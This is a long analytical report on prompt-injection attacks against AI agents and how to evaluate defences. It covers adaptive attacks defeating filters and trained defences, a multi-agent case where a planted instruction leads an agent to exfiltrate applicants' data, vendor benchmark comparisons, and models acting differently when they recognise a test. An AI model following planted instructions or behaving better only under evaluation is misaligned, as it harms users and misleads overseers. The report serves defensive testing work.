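Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the internals of the agents and the filters, access that outsiders don't have to commercial models. Both agents were small and are now old. The adapted attacks succeeded more often against the defended agents than the original texts did against undefended ones, but this doesn't mean that the defences made the agents more vulnerable, because the attacks differed too. To measure what a defence achieves, a tester has to run the same adaptive attacker against the agent with and without the defence.

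### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, made that comparison for most of the defences they tested on agents. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later took the work to USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against ten of them, the attack success rate reached about 90% or more in at least one set-up. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that the scoring hadn't counted failures as successes.

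Only eight of the twelve defences protected agents, which the team tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The other four protected chat models or text-processing systems without tools. By type of defence, the results were as follows:

- Instructions: attacks on agents with spotlighting or sandwiching succeeded at least 95% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. RPO, which protects chat models from harmful requests, fell to 98%.
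- Training: Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and fell to 96%. Circuit Breakers, for chat models, fell to 100%, as did StruQ, for text tasks.
- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor fell to 90% or more on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PIGuard to 71%.
- Hidden checks: MELON fell to 76% on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know about it, and to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Data Sentinel, for text tasks, was bypassed in every case.

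The table gives details for two of the agents. "Fixed" means AgentDojo's unchanged template, "adapted" means an automated search, and "tasks" means the share of AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks | GPT-5 Mini, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
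| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

The table omits the fixed template on GPT-5 Mini because the attack success rate was 0% in every row, including the one without a defence. A developer who tested any of these defences in that setup could truthfully report that no attack succeeded, but would have got the same result without the defence.

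On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 30% to zero, but they cut the rate for adapted attacks only to 71% and 89%, respectively. With PIGuard, the agent also completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as before. Filters that block harmless text reduce hijacking partly because the agent does less.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on instructions add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting lowered the adapted rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of completed tasks. With 80 scenarios, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 13 to 42 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, which may be right, but they didn't test it.

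Comparing Meta SecAlign with Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from, shows the effect of training most clearly. The training reduced the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but reduced the adaptive search's success rate only from 100% to 96%. The median number of attempts before the first success also rose from 14 to 37.

Nasr and colleagues point to a precedent in image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. This could also explain why the small model trained on the larger collection of attacks was hijacked more often in the November 2026 experiment, although that evidence was weak. A cleaner experiment would train copies of a model on equal numbers of attacks, with ten distinct tricks in one collection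 and a hundred in the other.

### Whether the attackers had too many attempts

The automated search could run the agent up to 800 times per scenario. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did. The participants' combined success was therefore due in large part to their number, while the search made only one attempt at each scenario, without restarting. Still, a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed working attacks in nearly a third of these scenarios.

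Nasr and colleagues say that participants defeated every challenge in the contest, but an appendix gives success rates of 0.0% for a few combinations, such as GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter. The scoring may explain the discrepancy, because the contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent finished the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the main results counted any attack in which the agent finished the attacker's task.

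Developers can object that no real attacker gets 800 attempts with feedback on each. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences work at all, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows a system's design and has plenty of computing power. Encryption is secure under that assumption because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors isn't secure in that sense.

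The search also needed far fewer than 800 attempts in most of the scenarios it broke. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 attempts without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed on a private copy of the same agent, then send the victim a single email. That email would still have to work in the victim's inbox, but CAISI's attacks also worked on user tasks that CAISI had not used to develop them.

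The objection is stronger when applied to what the attacker knows. The search fitted each text to one known user request, and against the filters it also used the filter's confidence that the text was an attack. Outsiders rarely have either piece of information. The results therefore show that these defences can't stop a well-informed attacker, but not how many ordinary attacks they would stop.

A defence that makes attacks harder without stopping them can still be worth having. Chen and colleagues ran the same adaptive search against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with and without BrowseSafe-Guard, a small filter they trained on their own collection of web attacks. The filter lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 60% with up to eight attempts per task, but only from 94% to 84% with up to 64. The average number of attempts per task rose from 9.7 to 17.0. The filter would help against an attacker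 who gets caught after a few failures, but not much against one who can practise in private.

### Filters and reworded attacks

Rewording an attack without feedback is a weaker test than an adaptive search, because earlier failures don't guide later versions. A defence that fails against reworded attacks is clearly inadequate, but passing doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who gets feedback.

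Even a change of format can affect how many attacks are detected. Chen and colleagues gave detectors the same web pages as HTML code, as Markdown (a simpler text format) and as an accessibility tree, the outline of a page that screen readers use. All three versions contained the full attack text. In Markdown, the share of attacks detected fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack, including attempts to give the agent a new role, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, perhaps because such orders are recognisable in any format. GPT-OSS 20B detected 74% of attacks in its best format, while 88% were detected in at least one of the three. The comparisons didn't vary the language, so they don't show how well the detectors would handle translated attacks.

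Detection rates mean little without false alarm rates. When Chen and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to act as detectors, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. It caught about 97% of attacks in HTML but flagged 14% of harmless pages, so an agent that reads 50 harmless pages a day would lose about seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of harmless pages but caught only about 80% of attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did better than both in HTML, where it flagged 1.4% of harmless pages, but it flagged 7.4% in Markdown.

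A model can also recognise an attack and follow it anyway. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on pages containing attacks, and separately asked the same models whether those pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the page in the separate test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the attack and followed it on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. The judge counted any visible step towards the attacker's instruction as following it, so these figures are not hijacking rates. Still, a developer can't infer how well an agent resists attacks from how well its model detects them.

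Adaptive attacks also got past BrowseSafe-Guard, a separate filter, in most tests on a working agent. The filter blocked 94.5% of the pages with original attacks, but the adaptive search still succeeded in 862 of the 1,024 tasks. In 848 of those, the successful text had passed the filter. In the other 14, the attack succeeded even though the filter blocked the page. Some of these attacks aimed only to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can do.

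One study of rewording seems to point the other way. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks of chat models, so its results don't measure hijacking. The defence first compares a request with a store of known jailbreaks. If nothing matches, a second stage compares it with descriptions of known jailbreaking strategies. In the test, a model reworded 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds each, until the first stage no longer found a match. Of these, 232 passed the first stage, 48 also passed the second, and 20 (1.4% of the total) produced a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the originals.

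This doesn't show that rewording helps the defender. The rewording model got feedback only from the first stage, so it had no guidance on getting past the second stage or keeping the jailbreak effective. The researchers suspect that the synonyms weakened the jailbreaks themselves, which is plausible because some of the originals relied on exact strings or encoded text that synonyms would ruin. A real attacker would also keep the originals. An attacker who tried both versions of every jailbreak would succeed with at least 4.9% of them, and with up to 6.3% if no jailbreak worked in both versions.

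The experiment somewhat supports combining different kinds of checks, since the second stage caught 184 of the 232 jailbreaks that the first missed. An attacker who received feedback from both stages might do much better.

### Designs that limit what an attack can do

All of these defences depend on a model, either the agent or a filter, reacting correctly to an attacker's text. CaMeL, a 2025 design for single agents, removes some of that dependence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it to groups of agents.

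A CaMeL agent uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The second model reads outside text when the program needs something summarised or extracted, but it can't call any tools. Its answer goes into a variable whose contents the planning model never sees. Conventional software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce rules before each tool call, for example that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

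Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, and an attacker has hidden in the notes an instruction to email a password to a stranger. The program has three steps: get the notes, have the reading model summarise them, and send the result to the colleague. Even if the reading model follows the hidden instruction, the program has no step that emails a stranger. Outside text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity, and it holds for any wording, provided the software implements the design correctly.

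The guarantee covers the agent's choice of actions but not the data those actions use. The attacker in the example could still make the summary false, which is a serious gap if the attacker only wants to change what the agent tells the user, as in most tasks of the adaptive web test. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the program may take the account number from the invoice, so a forged number could send the money to the attacker. To stop this, someone has to write a rule about which account numbers the agent may use.

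The guarantee also depends on correctly labelling text as trusted or untrusted, which can go wrong when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents in which a coordinator passed work to a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside email address as well.

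The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and it didn't change their programs. But the coordinator then put the summary, which still contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator's requests as coming from its user, so its planning model treated the attacker's instruction as a trusted request, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The system was hijacked even though each agent had followed the CaMeL design correctly.

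Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents send each other instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. They tested it with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The 0.2% rate for protecting each agent separately is misleadingly low, because the researchers had already demonstrated an attack that gets through and the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited that weakness. The 0.0% for multi-CaMeL would be equally weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because the design keeps planted instructions from reaching a planning model. It is not evidence about attacks that only change data, because the researchers ran all these tests without any rules on what data the tools may receive.

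The same reasoning applies to a much smaller test. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried a published attack, in which text planted in public data makes a database agent read a private database, on a group of separately protected CaMeL agents. It failed all five times. Five failures alone wouldn't rule out a success rate of 45%, but the attack needs an extra database call, and CaMeL's design prevents the planted text from adding one.

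CaMeL's guarantee limits the tasks an agent can complete. A program written in advance can't handle a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the steps depend on what the email says. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Their reason is sound, although five of them had helped to design CaMeL. They also note that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce the number an agent can complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the reduction under multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones. Better planning may help with complicated requests, but a model still can't plan steps that depend on an email it hasn't read.

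### What a defence claim should report

A developer who claims that a defence works should run the same adaptive attacker with and without the defence, and report both success rates. Readers also need to know how many attempts the attacker had, what it knew about the defence, and what feedback it received. Rates at several attempt limits are more informative than a rate at one, as the results for BrowseSafe-Guard at 8 and 64 attempts show. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also attack their own defence by hand, because they are best placed to know its weaknesses, and that they make it easy for others to attack it.

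Fixed and reworded attacks are still useful as a first test that takes little effort. The set should include the original texts and rewordings in several registers. A scenario should count as broken if any version works, so that a bad paraphrase can't make the defence look better. The developer also has to show that the attacks work without the defence. Otherwise, they may be attacks that would have failed anyway, like the fixed template that never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini.

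The report should say how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the defence, and how often a filter blocks harmless material. Attack success rates alone don't show whether a defence makes the agent less useful, because an agent that refuses every request has a rate of zero. With BrowseSafe-Guard, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

The developer of a design such as CaMeL should state which attacks its guarantee rules out and which tasks the agent can no longer do. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on scenarios where the agent's next step depends on outside text, because the design itself makes attacks fail in other scenarios.

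Finally, the developer should test the defence on at least one other model, because a defence that works on one model may fail on another. Spotlighting, for example, cut the success rate of adapted attacks on GPT-5 Mini by 28 percentage points and left ordinary performance intact. On Llama 3.3 70B, adapted attacks still succeeded 99% of the time, and the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 57% to 39%. Chen and colleagues reported nearly everything on this list for BrowseSafe-Guard, but their adaptive test covered only one agent model.

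## What a model update does to earlier results

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, so a company that had tested an agent running on Opus 4.8 had to ask twice in four months whether its results still applied. Developers publish their own results for each new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes a test by Gray Swan in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

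A score can fall like this for several reasons. The developer may have trained the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). The developer may also have changed the safeguards around the model or started sending some requests to another model. The testers may have changed the scenarios, settings or scoring. Of these, only further training changes the model itself, but several of these changes often happen at the same time.

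### One model with two sets of scores

The results for Opus 5 show how much a score can change without new weights. Anthropic published new results for the model when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In the table, the Gray Swan row gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The other percentages are the share of all attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios broken at least once in brackets. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts. None of these tests used safeguards designed against prompt injection.

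| Test of Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) |
| Computer use, with thinking | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Computer use, labelled "without thinking" | 0.39% (1 of 14) | 3.57% (4 of 14) |
| Browser, with thinking | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |

The Gray Swan score more than doubled. Between the two tests, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Anthropic also started requiring outside testers to leave on some filters that can pass a request to another model. Anthropic doesn't report how much each change contributed. If the original 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0% and every scenario counts equally, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to produce the new score.

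Comparing scores across the two system cards can mislead, because Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the July test and 4.8% on the September test. Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September is half of Opus 5's July score but about a fifth of Opus 5's September score. Comparing Opus 4.8's 5.5% in July with Opus 5's 4.8% in September would suggest almost no progress, although the July test showed a drop of nearly two thirds between those models.

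Gray Swan later found a mistake in the row labelled "without thinking". The July runs had used thinking, because a change in Anthropic's programming interface turned it on unless the tester explicitly set it. With the correct setting, successes rose from 11 in 2,800 attempts to 100. Passing requests to another model probably didn't cause the increase, since that also happened in the September runs with thinking, where the rate didn't rise. Thinking seemed to make a large difference to Opus 5 on this test in September, after seeming to make none in July, though the extra successes came from only a few scenarios.

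### When another model answers

In the coding test, routing could explain the whole rise. Anthropic's blocking classifiers screen for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When the cyber classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 can answer it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that the testers sent to Opus 5. If attacks on Opus 5's own answers still succeeded 0.56% of the time, a 4.3% success rate on the requests that went to Opus 4.8 would produce the 2.68%. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 itself succeeded 7.03% of the time in this test.

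In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. The attack success rates reported for the two Fable models, 9.70% and 9.26%, are therefore almost entirely measurements of Opus 4.8, and their similarity is weak evidence that the update changed little. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and no attack on those succeeded. They aren't a fair sample, because the classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered and may have diverted the most effective attacks.

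So a safeguard against one kind of misuse made agents easier to hijack by switching them to an older, less resistant model. A company can still use the 9.26% figure if its agent would trigger the classifier as often as these scenarios did, but the figure can't be used to tell whether Anthropic's training improved.

On the larger version of the benchmark, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 fallback runs, which Opus 4.8 answered, and in 4 of 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered. These counts are too small to support Anthropic's conclusion that fallbacks don't reduce robustness there. The 95% Wilson interval for the fallback runs is 0.01% to 0.34%, so their true rate could be nearly five times the 0.07% for Fable 5.1. Most fallbacks also happened in coding scenarios, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 4.1% in scenarios where the agent operates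 a graphical interface.

Two products with different names can have the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic said at their release, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the November versions the same way. The safeguards differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, the coding test shows that a cyber safeguard can also change the hijacking rate.

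In Anthropic's browser test, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 in July and in 18 of 110 against Fable 5 in September. Anthropic doesn't say what caused the difference. Dropping scenarios can't fully explain it, because if the 110 were part of the original 129, they would include at least 52 in which attackers had succeeded against Mythos 5. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 don't obviously explain it either, because attackers had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129.

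### Comparing versions in the same tests

The July system card shows the effect of new weights more fairly, because Anthropic ran several models through the same tests before fallbacks affected the results. The table shows the models with thinking and without added safeguards. The last three columns count the scenarios broken at least once.

| Model | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 200 attempts | Browser, 10 attempts |
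| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in all four tests, which would be hard to explain by chance. But the comparison probably favours the newer model. For the coding test, Gray Swan developed its automated attacker, Shade, against earlier models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so Opus 5 faced attacks that had worked on its predecessors. CAISI found that an upgraded Sonnet model resisted the old attacks but fell to new ones, which is a reason to be cautious about gains of this kind.

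Some updates have made models easier to hijack. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, including prompt injection. The evidence on Opus 5.5 is mixed. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes. But in the same card, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

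This weakness may lie in how the model handles text that users paste into their own messages, which Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists among the differences from Opus 5. If so, most tests of hijacking would miss it, because they plant the attack in a tool's output. When a user copies a stranger's email into the chat, any attack in the email arrives under the user's own role tag. A model could therefore improve on all the usual tests and still become easier to hijack through pasted text.

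### Different settings and different units

The July results also show why a single score can't represent a model version. Mythos 5 came second on Gray Swan's benchmark, and when it was released in June, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test. In the browser, attacks succeeded against it in 55% of scenarios. Sonnet 5 had the highest hijacking rate of the four models on Gray Swan's benchmark and the lowest in the browser. A team switching from Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5 would have expected more hijackings based on Gray Swan's benchmark and far fewer based on the browser test.

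Attack success rates varied even more for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack it in a coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with thinking turned on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so the safeguards may have protected only three scenarios.

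The 78.6% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The best-known figure for the Opus 4.8 browser agent, 31.5%, is a share of attempts, though readers can easily mistake it for a share of scenarios. The attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and about 406 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 63% of scenarios. Anthropic then added auto mode, which uses probes to look for planted instructions in tool results and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. With auto mode, one attempt succeeded, which is 0.08% of attempts and 0.8% of scenarios.

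The widely quoted result that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios was measured with auto mode on. Without auto mode, about 48 attempts succeeded, or 3.7% of the total. All of them were in 11 scenarios, where attacks worked almost half the time.

### What is known about OpenAI's and Google's models

When the Opus 4.6 system card appeared in February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. Google DeepMind has since published some, including results from its adaptive tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The closest equivalents for OpenAI's models are results that Gray Swan measured and Anthropic published.

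In the July test, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of its successor, so updating to Sol made practically no difference on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded more often against two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). In the larger September test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any model from another company, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

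These comparisons are limited because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The figures also cover only one benchmark, whereas Anthropic's own tables separate coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards. The benchmark figures therefore don't show whether a GPT or Gemini model that improved in one setting got worse in another.

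### Nearly solved, or tests that models have outgrown

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in the browser. There is evidence for optimism, since Opus 5 improved on its predecessor in every setting Anthropic tested, and the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 fell to 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Models from other companies still fail the benchmark often, so it isn't trivially easy. Smaller models seem to be improving as well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this for Haiku 5.5, and the adaptive attackers that Damianakis and Psounis ran against that model broke very few scenarios.

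The other reading is that the tests have become too easy for the models. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude models had saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection. It had just stopped using Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, the source of the Opus 4.5 figures, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Once scores are that high, a benchmark can't show whether the next update helps.

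The best evidence for this reading comes from a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts in each of the same 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in September, with thinking on.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
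| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3% to 91% because the attacker improved. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 can't account for most of the increase. Even if Opus 4.8 again answered 57% of the requests and every attack on it worked, attacks on Opus 5's own answers would still have had to succeed about 79% of the time. Opus 5's large advantage over Opus 4.8 in the July coding test may also have disappeared. In the Fable 5.1 runs, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, which implies a success rate of about 89% against Opus 4.8.

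Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive test, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used to evaluate it and gets 200 attempts at each. When nine in ten attempts succeed, one is usually enough, so the extra attempts matter little and the practice matters more. Nobody has reported how well these attacks work in scenarios that Shade hasn't seen, though CAISI's attacks did work on unseen tasks.

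Anthropic attributes the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 almost entirely to fallbacks, but its own counts suggest that the models differ as well. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, whereas some succeeded against direct answers from Fable 5 and Opus 5. A run with the cyber classifier turned off would show whether the models themselves differ.

The zero in the browser test is weaker evidence than it appears. In September, Anthropic said its red teamers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. It was describing the version with 110 scenarios, but the July version probably used attacks from the same source. The result shows that auto mode stops a set of attacks that worked well against an older model, but not what would happen if the attackers could revise them against auto mode. Earlier system cards included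 a bug bounty in which people attacked the latest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July results.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In Anthropic's general alignment audit, which is separate from its injection tests, the model's internal activations linked awareness of being tested to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Nobody yet knows whether it accounts for any of the fall in injection scores.

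For coding agents, the evidence favours the second reading, because one better attacker undid most of the apparent progress. For browser agents with auto mode, the question is open. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and these results don't contradict that.

### Whether a defence carries over to the next model

A defence can depend on the model it protects, as spotlighting does, so a filter or set of instructions tuned on one model may not work as well after an update. Very little research has measured this directly. The obvious experiment would be to tune a defence on one version, freeze it, and run a new adaptive search for attacks against the next version, with and without the defence.

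Anthropic's tables come closest, because they show similar probes on several models. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 by 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%, but on Sonnet 5 they cut it by only 19%. Without probes, Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant of the four models, but with probes Fable 5.1 was slightly better. Sonnet 5 may already resist the attacks that the probes can detect, which would mean that the attacks that still work on it are mostly ones the probes also miss. If so, the same probes will tend to help less as the underlying model improves.

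The earlier attacker produced a similar contrast. In July, probes cut its success rate on Opus 4.8 in coding by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. On Mythos 5, the rate went from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from 36 successes to about 33 in 8,000 attempts, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, chance could hide a moderate benefit, but a developer couldn't have assumed that the 70% reduction would carry over to the new model.

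On Opus 4.8 with thinking, the probes removed 70% of successful attacks in coding but only 28% in computer use, where the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8 out of 14.

Auto mode has carried over between models much better. In the browser tests, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 or Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, and almost none succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The only successful attack recorded for Fable 5 came after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Blocking dangerous tool calls may depend less on how the model interprets an attack than filtering incoming text does. But all of these attacks were replayed, and none had been adapted to auto mode.

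### How to retest after an update

Before testing an agent, the tester should record its thinking setting and the date, as well as the details that any attack success rate needs. Every setting should be explicit, since a changed default caused Gray Swan's runs to be mislabeled. If the provider routes some requests to other models, the log should show which model answered each one. It is also worth saving a copy of any system card used for comparison, since its scores may be corrected later. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists corrections to reported scores within two weeks of publication.

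The tester should next rerun a fixed collection of attacks and scenarios, the anchor set, on both versions. It should include attacks that worked on the old version, to find out what the update fixed, and attacks that failed, to find out what it broke. The set should cover several techniques and every setting in which the agent works, including those where users paste in text themselves. The tester must use the same software and judge for both versions, and should compare the results pair by pair.

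Rerunning the old version, even when its results are on file, prevents the common mistake of attributing to the update a drop that is partly due to chance. Suppose the anchor set contains 200 attacks that each worked once on the old version, and 90 of them work on the new version. The success rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 45%. But some of the original successes were lucky, and when the tester reruns the attacks on the old version, only 130 work again. The update therefore accounts for a fall from 65% to 45%. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, the tester can rescore saved transcripts with the current judge, but can't rule out luck or changes in the software.

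After that, the tester should search for new attacks on the new version, give the same attacker the same number of attempts against the old version, and try each collection of attacks on both versions. An invented example shows why. Each cell gives the attack success rate in scenarios that the attacker hadn't practised on.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks developed on the old version | 40% | 10% |
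| Attacks developed on the new version | 25% | 35% |

The update appears to have removed three quarters of the problem when only the old attacks are tested, but the rate falls only from 40% to 35% when attacks are developed for each version. The update has mostly changed which attacks work. The improvement would be much more convincing if the new search had found no attack with a success rate above 10%, provided that the attacker had enough skill and attempts to break the old version.

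To find out why a score changed, the tester should change one part at a time. A developer can run the new weights with the old safeguards, then add the new safeguards, then turn on routing. An outside customer usually can't do this, but can report the overall rate and a separate rate for each model that answered. If the benchmark has to change, the tester should run at least one model on both versions. Anthropic did this with Opus 5, and the two results, 2.0% and 4.8%, showed that the newer test was harder.

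The report should give the anchor results and the new search results separately, because their average would depend on how many attacks of each kind the tester happened to include. With both, it should also give the share of ordinary tasks each version completes.

Providers can change safeguards and routing without announcing a new model, so a company should also rerun a small part of the anchor set regularly, for instance every month. A sudden change in those results, or in the share of requests that another model answers, is a reason to repeat the whole procedure even if the model's name hasn't changed.
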